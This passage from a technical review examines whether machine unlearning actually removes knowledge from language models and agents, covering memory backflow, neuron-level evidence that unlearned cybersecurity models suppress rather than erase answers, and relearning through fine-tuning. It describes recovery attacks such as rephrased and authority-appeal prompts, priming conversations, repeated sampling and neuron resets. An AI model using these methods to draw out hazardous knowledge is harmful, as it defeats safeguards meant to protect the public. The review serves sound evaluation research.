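| KL minimization | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |

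Of the three methods, KL minimization appeared to cause the most forgetting in Qwen3-8B when the model was tested alone (a score of 16.8), but it caused the least in the full agent (36.9). A developer who chose a method by testing the model alone would have picked the worst of the three for the agent.

Under the paper's definition, each method's result is its highest forget score in any set-up. For Qwen3-8B, that is 22.0 for gradient difference, 27.5 for NPO and 36.9 for KL minimization. For Llama-3.1-8B, NPO is best at 32.1, and the other two are above 44. These figures are lower limits on what someone could recover, because Lin and colleagues used ordinary questions and no adversarial prompts. They also didn't run the original models with memory or search, so nobody can check the second condition for the full agents.

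The bare Qwen3-8B's score of 16.8 is also less impressive than it looks, because KL minimization had made the model bad at answering questions about any of the authors. Its retain score had fallen from 43.4 to 19.1.

### Low scores with search

Search lowered the forget score in all six cases, but it also lowered the retain score, on average from 34.9 to 17.3. The lower forget scores are therefore not evidence of better unlearning, since the agents did worse on all questions, including those about authors they were supposed to remember.

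Many of Qwen3-8B's low scores come from empty replies, which score zero. With search, the gradient-difference version returned an empty reply to 58.0% of forget questions and 52.9% of retain questions. On the forget questions, the rate was 24.5% for KL minimization and 29.0% for NPO. Excluding empty replies raises KL minimization's forget score with search from 14.9 to about 19.7, which is higher than its score without tools. This correction is rough, because the questions the agent answered may be easier than those it left blank, but the agent clearly hadn't forgotten more with search than without tools.

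Llama-3.1-8B almost never gave an empty reply, and it called the search tool on about 96% of forget questions after gradient difference or KL minimization, but its answers were worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that the altered weights conflict with the search results. The damage that Peng and colleagues found, also with TOFU and one of the same models, offers little support for this, because records from memory supply outside facts too, and they raised retain scores by about 22 points on average. A general inability to use supplied text therefore can't explain why search lowered them. The trouble more likely lies in how these models handle search, but without a run of the original models in the same set-up, we can't tell whether unlearning caused it.

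After KL minimization, the full Qwen3-8B agent used the search tool on only 0.5% of forget questions and 0.1% of retain questions, so search contributed almost nothing to its high scores.

The scores are also hard to interpret because a reply can score well above zero without containing any of the right facts. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the NPO version of Qwen3-8B had to explain how Raven Marais's early life shaped the author's style. The correct answer mentions a lawyer father and a zoologist mother. On its own, the model mentioned neither and scored 22.5%. With search, it described a different author, Simon Makoni, and scored 16.9%. A score of 16.8 could therefore come from a model that remembers almost nothing or from one that remembers a few answers well.

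### Did the memory contain the forgotten authors?

Lin and colleagues contradict themselves about what the agents could look up. In the caption to their first figure, they state that the memory and the profile store "contain no record of the forget entity", but in the text they write that memory "restores access to target knowledge". They also describe a search collection with records for all 200 authors in TOFU.

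The scores fit the caption better, at least for memory. Adding memory raised retain scores by about 22 points on average and forget scores by only about 4. If the memory had covered the forgotten authors, the two gains should have been about equal.

The memory almost certainly held nothing useful about the forgotten authors. The gap could also have arisen if the memory held useful records that the unlearned models couldn't use, since Peng and colleagues found that unlearned models struggle to use forgotten facts even when the prompt contains them. But the results for Llama-3.1-8B after KL minimization make this unlikely. That model had barely forgotten anything, with a forget score of 47.9 compared with 49.8 for the original, so it should have been able to use any records it received. Memory raised its retain score from 50.4 to 71.2, but its forget score fell slightly, to 45.9.

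The evidence about the search collection is weaker because search lowered both scores. The reply about Simon Makoni is at least what we would expect if a search for Raven Marais found no profile. The simplest reading is that the 200 records belong to the complete benchmark and that Lin and colleagues left out the ten forgotten authors when they ran these tests.

If so, the memory didn't supply the deleted facts, and the rise in Qwen3-8B's forget scores needs another explanation. Records about other authors could have supplied stock phrases that happened to match the correct answers. They could also have stabilized a damaged model enough for it to express what its weights still held. With memory, the NPO version of Qwen3-8B correctly mentioned that Marais's mother was a zoologist, which it hadn't done without memory. That detail could have come from the weights, or by chance from a record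 about someone else. Lin and colleagues could separate these explanations by rerunning the test with irrelevant text in the memory.

AUBench therefore has a sound definition but hasn't yet tested the danger it describes, in which an agent's memory still holds a fact its weights have lost. Testing this would require leaving the forgotten authors in memory and comparing results before and after deleting them.

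### Unlearning the weights and the memory together

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) had already proposed a method in February 2026 that covers both the weights and the memory. It uses the term "backflow" for the danger that information deleted from one will return from the other. Suppose an owner deletes a patient's diagnosis from an agent's memory but the weights still hold it. The agent may mention the diagnosis in a later conversation and save that conversation, which puts the diagnosis back into memory. A fact removed from the weights can also return to them if the agent retrieves a stored copy and its developer later trains it on the resulting conversations.

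Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), cleans the memory first so that training doesn't put the fact back into the weights:

1. It adds the unwanted records to a blocklist, so that the agent can no longer retrieve them.
2. It traces everything that the agent derived from those records, such as summaries. It deletes an item if no other record supports it and keeps the item if one does.
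3. It deletes the records themselves.
4. It trains the weights with the loss below.

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda T^2\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rand}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The second pulls the model's predictions on forget questions towards those of $\pi_{\text{rand}}$, a network with random weights, whose predictions reflect no learned knowledge. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of this pull, and $T$ is a temperature that smooths the predictions. This loss is meant to make the model's predictions on forget questions uncertain, whereas gradient ascent can make them confidently wrong.

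Wang and colleagues tested SBU on II-Medical-8B, a medical language model, with a memory of 2,000 entries. The forget set was 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. After unlearning, the memory system's accuracy fell from 78% to 14% on the forget set and rose from 54% to 56% on retained questions. In a short test with two stored items, the agent could no longer retrieve the deleted item but could still retrieve the one it was meant to keep.

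The complete agent still answered 73.0% of the forget questions correctly, down from 89.3%. Xu and colleagues cite this as a reason to treat retrieval and answering separately. But much of the 73% may not be leakage, because the questions test general medical knowledge. The model scored 92.5% on similar questions it had never seen. A model that had never trained on the forget questions would presumably score about the same on them, so SBU may have made the model worse at those questions than if it had never trained on them.

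Results were more favourable on the privacy test, a membership inference attack. The attacker's score fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

It is less clear that both halves of the method are necessary. On MedQA, training the weights without cleaning the memory lowered forget accuracy to 74.3%, almost as far as the full method, while cleaning only the memory lowered it to 85.7%. But on another exam collection, MedMCQA, rebuilding the memory without the forgotten records and leaving the weights unchanged lowered forget accuracy to 72.0%, close to SBU's 71.3%. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the results differ between the two collections. Their evidence for backflow itself is a case study rather than a measured rate.

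The second step of SBU also leaves a gap. The procedure keeps a summary that draws on one deleted record and one retained record, so the summary might still contain the deleted fact. The formal description in the same paper, however, would delete that summary. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random codes in users' past conversations, let an agent store and summarise the conversations, and then deleted the codes from the original records. They could still recover the codes from the summaries in about 20% of cases, roughly as often as when they deleted nothing.

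Deleting or redacting the affected summaries as well brought the rate to zero. Chen and colleagues report the same result for writing new summaries from the cleaned records, but Xu and colleagues give a rate of about 10% for that option, perhaps from an earlier version of the study. The deletion tests used only 50 conversation histories and counted only exact copies of the codes. A computer-use agent's notes on how it got into a server would be harder to erase, because a summary could describe the method in different words.

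## Whether the knowledge is gone: unlearned cybersecurity models examined from inside

Researchers can't search a model's weights to confirm that knowledge is gone, as they can search an agent's memory file for a deleted record, so most have judged unlearning by what a model writes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, instead examined the neurons of publicly released models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

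*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that the study covered 23 unlearned models. A single model had about 460,000 neurons, which is typical of small models such as Zephyr-7B. The models answered written questions and did not operate a computer.

### Picking a letter and ranking the full answers

The usual WMDP test gives the model a question with four options and checks which letter it picks. To score well, a model has to retrieve the fact, match it to an option and produce the right letter. If unlearning disrupts any of these steps, accuracy falls towards 25%.

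In a second test, Shone and Dunlap dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. For example, an invented question might ask which port encrypted web traffic uses by default, with 443 as option A and three wrong numbers as B, C and D. An unlearned model might give the letters probabilities of 24%, 27%, 25% and 24%, so it would wrongly pick B. Without the letters, the same model might give "443" a probability of 0.4% and each wrong number 0.1%. All four are low because the model now mostly produces junk after such questions, but the right answer is still four times as likely as each wrong one.

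According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. On the lettered test alone, some of the 23 looked as if they had forgotten everything, with scores that had fallen to nearly 25%.

Even a model that hasn't undergone unlearning can pick the wrong letter on a question it can answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They traced the errors to an internal feature associated with refusal, which kept the model from attending to the right option. Weakening that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

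The ranking test also has a weakness, because a right answer can come first just by sounding more plausible than the others, and some WMDP questions are easy to guess from the options alone. The ideal comparison would be a model that had never read about cybersecurity. Still, random guessing would put the right answer first only a quarter of the time, so easy questions alone probably don't explain why it came first more than half the time in 14 models.

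### Blocking the answer near the output

To find out how the models hid their answers, Shone and Dunlap looked at neurons in the MLP layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector $\mathbf{w}$, multiplied by the neuron's activation $a$, to the numbers $\mathbf{h}$ that the model is passing from layer to layer:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + a\,\mathbf{w}$$

The neuron's vector is the same for every text, so researchers can read it to see which words the neuron makes more likely. They can then check whether unlearning changed the neuron's activation, which varies with the text.

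Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that this makes neurons easier to interpret than researchers had thought. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its role is consistent across these unrelated subjects, since it adds "John" in both cases. Disabling it to erase the hacking tool would also affect a fact about the Bible, which shows why precise removal is hard. At the AI company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, independently concluded that neurons can be described concisely and behave predictably.

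Four of the unlearning methods acted mainly near the model's output: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO), and TAR, which aims to make unlearning survive further training. In these models, 凤凰网 reports, the right answer seems to emerge partway through the layers and then get overridden shortly before the last one. The neurons responsible for overriding it were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning made their activations 3 to 50 times as strong, and up to hundreds of times as strong with TAR.

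A toy example shows how this can hide an answer. Suppose the middle layers give the right answer a score of 8 and the best wrong answer a score of 6. A late neuron has an activation of 0.2 and lowers the right answer's score by 0.5 per unit of activation. It subtracts only 0.1, so the right answer still scores higher, at 7.9. If unlearning makes the activation 50 times as strong, the neuron subtracts 5 and the right answer's score drops to 3, below the wrong answer's 6, even though the middle layers still give the right answer an 8.

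This result makes sense because the forget terms in gradient ascent and NPO depend only on the model's output probabilities. Training can satisfy them by changing the last layers, without altering the earlier layers that retrieve the fact. If the strengthened neurons also fire more on ordinary text, they could account for some of the general damage that gradient ascent causes.

### Cybersecurity text as a trigger

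In the other group of models, cybersecurity text triggers a disruption of the internal computation. Shone and Dunlap call this mechanism "backdoor"-like, the same comparison that Dang and colleagues had made for RMU. The methods that looked most successful on the lettered test belong to this group, so the lowest scores did not indicate the most thorough removal.

凤凰网 doesn't name the methods in the trigger group. RMU would fit, because it disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. In an example from *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, the original model gives a sensible answer about a processor's instruction set, while the RMU version produces disconnected words and blank lines. *KUDA* (2026) introduces a newer method that also works on a model's internal representations. Its stated aim is to disrupt the model's use of the target knowledge, which is closer to suppressing the knowledge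 than removing it.

This kind of suppression also seems to differ from ordinary refusal. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material by six methods, and found a clean internal direction controlling refusal in only one of them.

### Evidence that the answers were still there

In several of the cybersecurity models, Shone and Dunlap reset a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. This suggests that the models still held the knowledge, but the reset itself might have restored the facts, because it copied the neurons from the original model. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, raise a similar objection to other tests, some of which add so much information that they may reteach the model what it had forgotten.

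The small number of neurons makes that explanation less likely here. When Shone and Dunlap tried to erase single facts in their companion study, 15 of the 18 facts required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons each. A few dozen neurons are therefore more likely to have been blocking many answers than storing them.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence. Unlearning had shifted the models' internal activity on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Shone and Dunlap cancelled only that shift in models treated with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. The share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%. A single shift common to all the questions can't tell a model which of four answers is right on each one. The models must have been getting that information from their own weights. (CUT is probably the method that Li and colleagues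 released with the first version of WMDP, before they developed RMU.)

### Did any model come closer to removal?

The other nine models did not rank the right answer first on most questions, but at least some of them probably still contained the knowledge. The K-FADE and CUT models, at 32% to 47%, would also have fallen short of a majority, yet most of the answers returned once the shift was gone. 凤凰网 doesn't list the nine or identify any method as having removed the knowledge.

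A low ranking score can also reflect lucky guesses before unlearning. Zephyr-7B originally got 44.0% of the cybersecurity questions right. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew only about 25 of every 100 answers and guessed another 19 correctly. If researchers select questions based on the letters the model chose, many of the answers that seem to have disappeared may have been lucky guesses. Running the ranking test on the original model would show how much guessing affects the score.

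Real removal might look more like one of the companion study's experiments. Shone and Dunlap disrupted the neurons that helped a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It had lost the fact but still used the remaining clues to give a plausible answer, as someone who had never learned the fact might.

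How far training goes could also matter. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examined models along a straight line between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 + t\,(\theta_u - \theta_0), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

As the models moved along the line, they first stopped repeating the target text word for word and only later lost the ability to answer questions about it. A developer who stopped at the first stage would therefore have suppressed little more than the wording. Even the later stage doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because the researchers judged it by the models' outputs.

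### Small systems with visible storage

Researchers can check directly whether something is gone from a system if it is small enough for them to know where everything is stored. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The researchers trained such a network to stop outputting one feature, B, while still outputting others, including A.

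Suppose the network stores features A and B in a single number, $h = A - B$, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. It computes the score $-h + c$ and reports B only if the score is above zero. The bias, $c$, is originally 0. Changing it to −2 stops the network from ever reporting B but leaves $h$ unchanged.

| Input | Stored number $h$ | Original score for B | Score after suppression | Suppressed score without its minus sign |
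|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| B only | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The network now never reports B, but restoring the bias to 0 makes it detect B correctly again. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed scores makes them positive but doesn't recover the detector, because the scores are then highest when B is absent. The researchers found the same pattern in networks that stored two features in opposite directions, where restoring the saved bias worked but taking the absolute value failed on inputs without B.

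A recovery test must therefore show that a model can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, not only that it produces output again. The ranking test meets this standard because it requires the correct answer to rank above three wrong ones. A jailbreak test falls short if it counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a success, since the reply could be wrong.

Genuine deletion is possible when each fact makes a separate contribution to the stored total. *Kathleen Remembers* describes a memory of this kind. It combines each fact's key $k_i$ with its value $v_i$ and adds the results together, so deleting fact $j$ is a subtraction:

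$$M = \sum_i k_i \circledast v_i, \qquad M' = M - k_j \circledast v_j$$

*Kathleen Remembers* (2026) reports 82.5% accuracy in tests with five facts before one was deleted. After the deletion, accuracy was 4.3% on the deleted fact, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, and 84.1% on the other four. Reading the memory alone gave 3.5% accuracy on the deleted fact, so no later part of the system was hiding that fact.

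The subtraction works because the system can calculate exactly what each fact added. SKU can only estimate what to subtract, because it works on ordinary weights, and nobody knows which part of a weight comes from which fact.

### Microsoft's stress test on fictional authors

Prompts alone can sometimes reveal that a model still holds information it seemed to have forgotten. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, using TOFU's 200 fictional authors and a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, presented the work in November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a post on Microsoft Research's blog.

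The researchers compared six methods. Four of them, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, change the model's weights. AltPO resembles NPO but also rewards plausible alternative answers. SPUL and ICUL change only what the model receives along with the question. The main score, Forget Quality, statistically compares each model with one trained without the forgotten authors, and the best possible score is 1. When the models had to forget 20 authors, SPUL scored 0.001 and ICUL scored 0.006, so the researchers left both out of the stress test.

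For that test, the models had to forget two authors, covered by 40 questions in total. Another language model wrote prompts in eight styles and revised the ones that failed. A judge model then scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The original model leaked 87.5% of the time on average.

| Method | Forget Quality | Leaks, direct questions | Leaks, appeals to authority | Leaks, multiple choice | Leaks, average of all eight styles |
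|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 47.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 45.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 87.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

SimNPO had an almost perfect Forget Quality score but still leaked three quarters of the time. Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap to strategic prompting, but direct questions drew out the knowledge nearly as well as elaborate ones. Much of the gap may therefore come from the score, since a statistical comparison on only 40 questions can easily miss a real difference. Multiple-choice prompts produced the fewest leaks with every method, which fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that this format can understate what a model knows.

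The leak rates are probably too high, though. In the researchers' main example, SimNPO's model correctly gives Kuwait City, Kuwait as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model that was never trained on this author could guess that from the surname. A person who checked ten replies found that the judge had counted two plausible but false answers as leaks and missed one real leak. Gupta and colleagues don't give a leak rate for a model trained without the two authors, which would show how much of the 73% to 84% is guesswork.

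The questions that leaked most were largely different for each method, and the correlations between methods ranged from −0.02 to 0.29. If easily guessed questions explained all the leaks, the same questions should have leaked most under every method, so some of the leaks are probably real.

The researchers also asked the questions in seven other languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. This doesn't show that changing the language protects the information, because the test measured how much wording a reply shared with the reference answer. If those answers were in English, a correct reply in Arabic or Hindi would have scored close to zero. The leak rate in both of those languages was zero for all four methods.

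*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) used a similar set of 40 questions and found that a single priming conversation completely undid SimNPO's unlearning. Another test in the paper gives the model two true facts about an author before asking for a third. Such hints might reteach the model a little, as Feng and colleagues warn, but they don't directly supply the missing answer.

### Is hiding the knowledge enough behind a company's service?

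Someone who uses a model only through a company's service can send it prompts but can't reset its neurons. Many services also don't reveal the probabilities of answers the model didn't give. If no prompt gets past the block, an answer blocked in the last layers is as unavailable to that user as one that has been erased. Li and colleagues recommended RMU for models kept on a company's servers for much the same reason.

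Some methods may resist prompts better than the ones Gupta and colleagues tested. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that held up well on TOFU against rephrased questions, jailbreaks, automatically generated strings of text and attempts to infer the training data. Its protection weakened when an attacker could train the model on the forgotten material. A company can prevent such training by not offering fine-tuning.

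Repeated attempts are harder to prevent. Researchers often test unlearning only on a model's most likely answer, but services usually pick words partly at random. *Leak@k* reports that forgotten information reliably reappears under such sampling with almost all existing methods. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of containing a forgotten fact, 64 answers would have a 96% chance of revealing it at least once. An agent might generate that many replies in one long task.

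The company also has refusals and filters, so suppression doesn't have to hide the knowledge perfectly. How much it adds depends on whether it fails on the same prompts as the other defences. If a jailbreak got past the refusals one time in ten and past the suppression one time in five, and the failures were independent, it would get past both only one time in fifty. If every prompt that got past the refusals also got past the suppression, suppression would add nothing. None of these experiments measured how much the failures overlap.

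Suppression may also make the service worse for legitimate users. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for harmless questions that unlearned models could no longer answer. In up to 98.7% of their test cases, the unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to questions that the original model could answer. Before releasing an unlearned computer-use agent, a company would need to test it on routine tasks with security-related text on the screen.

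## How further training brings the knowledge back

Further training often brings unlearned knowledge back quickly, and the training data doesn't need to contain that knowledge. Developers could therefore undo unlearning by accident, because they usually train a base model further to turn it into an agent. Almost all the evidence comes from language models answering written questions, and none of it comes from an unlearned agent.

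### A test with facts that don't reveal each other

A test that retrains a model on forgotten material may simply reteach it. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and the year Pac-Man came out (1980). After a model had unlearned a whole set of facts, they retrained it on four fifths of them and asked about the rest. If the retrained model answers those remaining questions correctly more often than guessing allows, its weights must still have held the information after unlearning.

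The test estimates something that nobody can calculate directly. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning process. Removal is complete only if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

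Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama-3-8B and four sets of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, questions from WMDP with near-duplicates removed, and invented birthdays. The model had learned the first three during its original training, while the researchers taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. They tried gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Retraining used 628 facts and the final test used 157. The researchers measured

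$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. That somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because both models' accuracies include lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scored 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scored 53% after retraining. The recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained about 80% of the original's margin over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge. Retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained material to 25%.

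The birthdays were different. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes those changes easier to reverse. Results on TOFU's fictional authors, whom models also learn about through fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for hacking knowledge. (An earlier version of the birthday set accidentally contained a few duplicate names, and in that version the facts did come back.)

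The test can prove that information survived, but not that it was removed. A method might pass by hiding each fact in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger tried to imitate this by making a model hide some birthdays while still giving others, but retraining raised accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. The test also can't be used for skills such as coding, which make up much of what an agent needs to attack a computer, because practice on one coding problem helps with the next.

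### Why relearning is quick

A toy model shows how surviving structure speeds up relearning. Suppose a model's score for a correct answer is $u \times v$, where $u$ is how strongly the weights store the fact and $v$ is a gate that many facts share. Unlearning has closed the gate, so $v = 0$, but $u$ is still 1. A second model never learned the fact, so its $u$ is 0.01 and its $v$ is 0. Both models score 0. Training then moves the score towards 1 by repeating this step:

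$$v \leftarrow v + 0.1\,(1 - uv)\,u, \qquad u \leftarrow u + 0.1\,(1 - uv)\,v$$

The first model passes a score of 0.5 after 6 steps, and the second after about 55. Each number changes in proportion to the other, and both start close to zero in the second model.

The shared gate also explains how a fact can return without being in the further training data. After ten steps on the first fact, the first model's gate is open to about 0.65. Another fact stored behind the same gate with a strength of 1 now also scores about 0.65, even though the model was not trained on it in any of those steps. If unlearning had reduced that fact's own $u$ to zero, opening the gate would not have brought it back. Real models are far messier, but Shone and Dunlap found a comparable pattern when cancelling one common shift brought back many hidden answers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a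 similar but more general mathematical account, though it covers only knowledge gained by fine-tuning.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the effect in small models trained from scratch. One model learned from English and Korean text, and another, called the oracle, from English alone. The researchers then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two models almost completely agreed. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had then unlearned Korean about as well as any model could.

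They then trained both models on Korean. The bilingual model regained the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which had started from random weights and also learned to copy the oracle, was about as slow as the oracle. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the forgotten skills. In both cases, the models' outputs were nearly the same before this training, so the difference in speed must have come from knowledge that remained in the weights.

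### Copying the unlearned model into fresh weights

Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues use it to remove knowledge. They first suppress the knowledge with ordinary unlearning, then train a model with random weights to copy the unlearned model. The training text can include unlabelled Korean documents, because the new model learns to match the unlearned model's predictions rather than the words that come next in the text. In some tests, the copy resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained without the forgotten material.

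The drawback is cost, since the copy needs as many training steps as the original model did. Lee and colleagues therefore also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them and then repairs the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of each weight is lost, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 before the noise is added. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but the repair longer.

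At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unlearned material, and used 60–80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires labels for all of it. For a large model, though, even 60% of the compute needed for retraining is an enormous amount.

The copy also has the unlearned model's faults. In the arithmetic test, the best unlearning method had already lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to about 80%. RMU had lowered it to 62%, and distillation from the RMU model worked less well. A hidden preference for right answers, like the one Shone and Dunlap's ranking test revealed, might also carry over, but Lee and colleagues didn't test for this.

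Their results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. They applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, so every weight simply shrank by a quarter. The model relearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material more slowly than after unlearning alone. But its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. More damage was out of the question, because the model couldn't recover from it:

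| Share of each weight removed ($\alpha$) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% (same as guessing) |

Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's original training. In the smaller experiments, repair at $\alpha = 0.6$ took roughly 20–35% of the original data, which for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. A large AI company could afford that, but until one tries it, the method's success on realistic models is a projection.

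An agent's repair data, like CKU's scoring data, would probably have to include trajectories. Otherwise the developer might have to retrain the agent to operate a screen.

### Changing only what is specific to a fact

Sondej and Yang, in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, try to avoid damaging the model in the first place. They observed that ordinary unlearning affects far more than its target. When they computed an update to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" in a small Llama model, it also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Most of the update acted on things the two sentences share, such as the idea of a capital city.

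In their view, this is also why forgotten facts return so easily. Unlearning breaks general concepts that the hidden facts depend on, and further training on other data that contain the same concepts repairs them.

The remedy relies on how a layer's weights change during training. For one token, the update is proportional to $g\,a^{\top}$, where $a$ is the list of activations entering the layer and $g$ is the gradient, which shows how the layer's output should change. The update's effect on another fact is proportional to the overlap between the two facts' activations. Suppose the France sentence has activations $(5, 1, 0)$ and the Spain sentence has $(5, 0, 1)$, where the first number is the part they share. The overlap, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, is 26 for France with itself and 25 for France with Spain, so unlearning the France fact damages the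 Spain fact 96% as much. If the shared part is removed first, the France activations used in the update become $(0, 1, 0)$. Their overlap is then 1 with the France sentence and 0 with the Spain sentence, so the update doesn't affect the Spain fact.

The full algorithm does this with thousands of numbers at once:

1. The model reads the forget set, and the program records the activations and gradients at each MLP layer it trains.
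2. The program finds their average and their principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most across the forget set. These mostly reflect common features of the text.
3. On the next pass through the forget set, it removes the average direction and the leading components from every activation and gradient. Sondej and Yang settled on 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients.
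4. It calculates the weight update from what is left, and may also train briefly on a retain set.
5. It finds the components again after each pass, because they drift, and stops when the model's loss on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%.

With $a'$ for the activations after removal of the average direction and $p_i$ for the components, the third step is

$$a_{\text{specific}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{24} (a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

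The loss in this procedure pushes the MLP layers' outputs on forget text away from their original values. Like RMU, the method disrupts the model's internal processing, but its update is much narrower.

### How well the narrow update held

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, using Deeb and Roger's approach of retraining on some facts and testing on others. After retraining, the remaining drop in accuracy was more than 30 times as large with CIR as with the best rival, Circuit Breakers. CIR also did about a thirtieth of the damage to general performance, because the rivals had been allowed to raise the loss on Wikipedia text by 3%. When the rivals were limited to a 0.1% increase, none lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. CIR took under 3 seconds of computing per fact on one graphics processor, far less than distillation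 needs.

The ratio of 30 may overstate the difference, because Circuit Breakers barely lowered accuracy. If it had lowered accuracy by half a point, a ratio of 30 would mean a drop of 15 points. The absolute figures from the researchers' search for good settings, which allowed the Wikipedia loss to rise by 0.5% and used no retain set, are easier to interpret. The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions after retraining, for the best range of layers.

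| Method | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers' loss alone | 57.2% |
| The same loss with CIR | 43.7% |
| CIR with its own loss | 37.4% |

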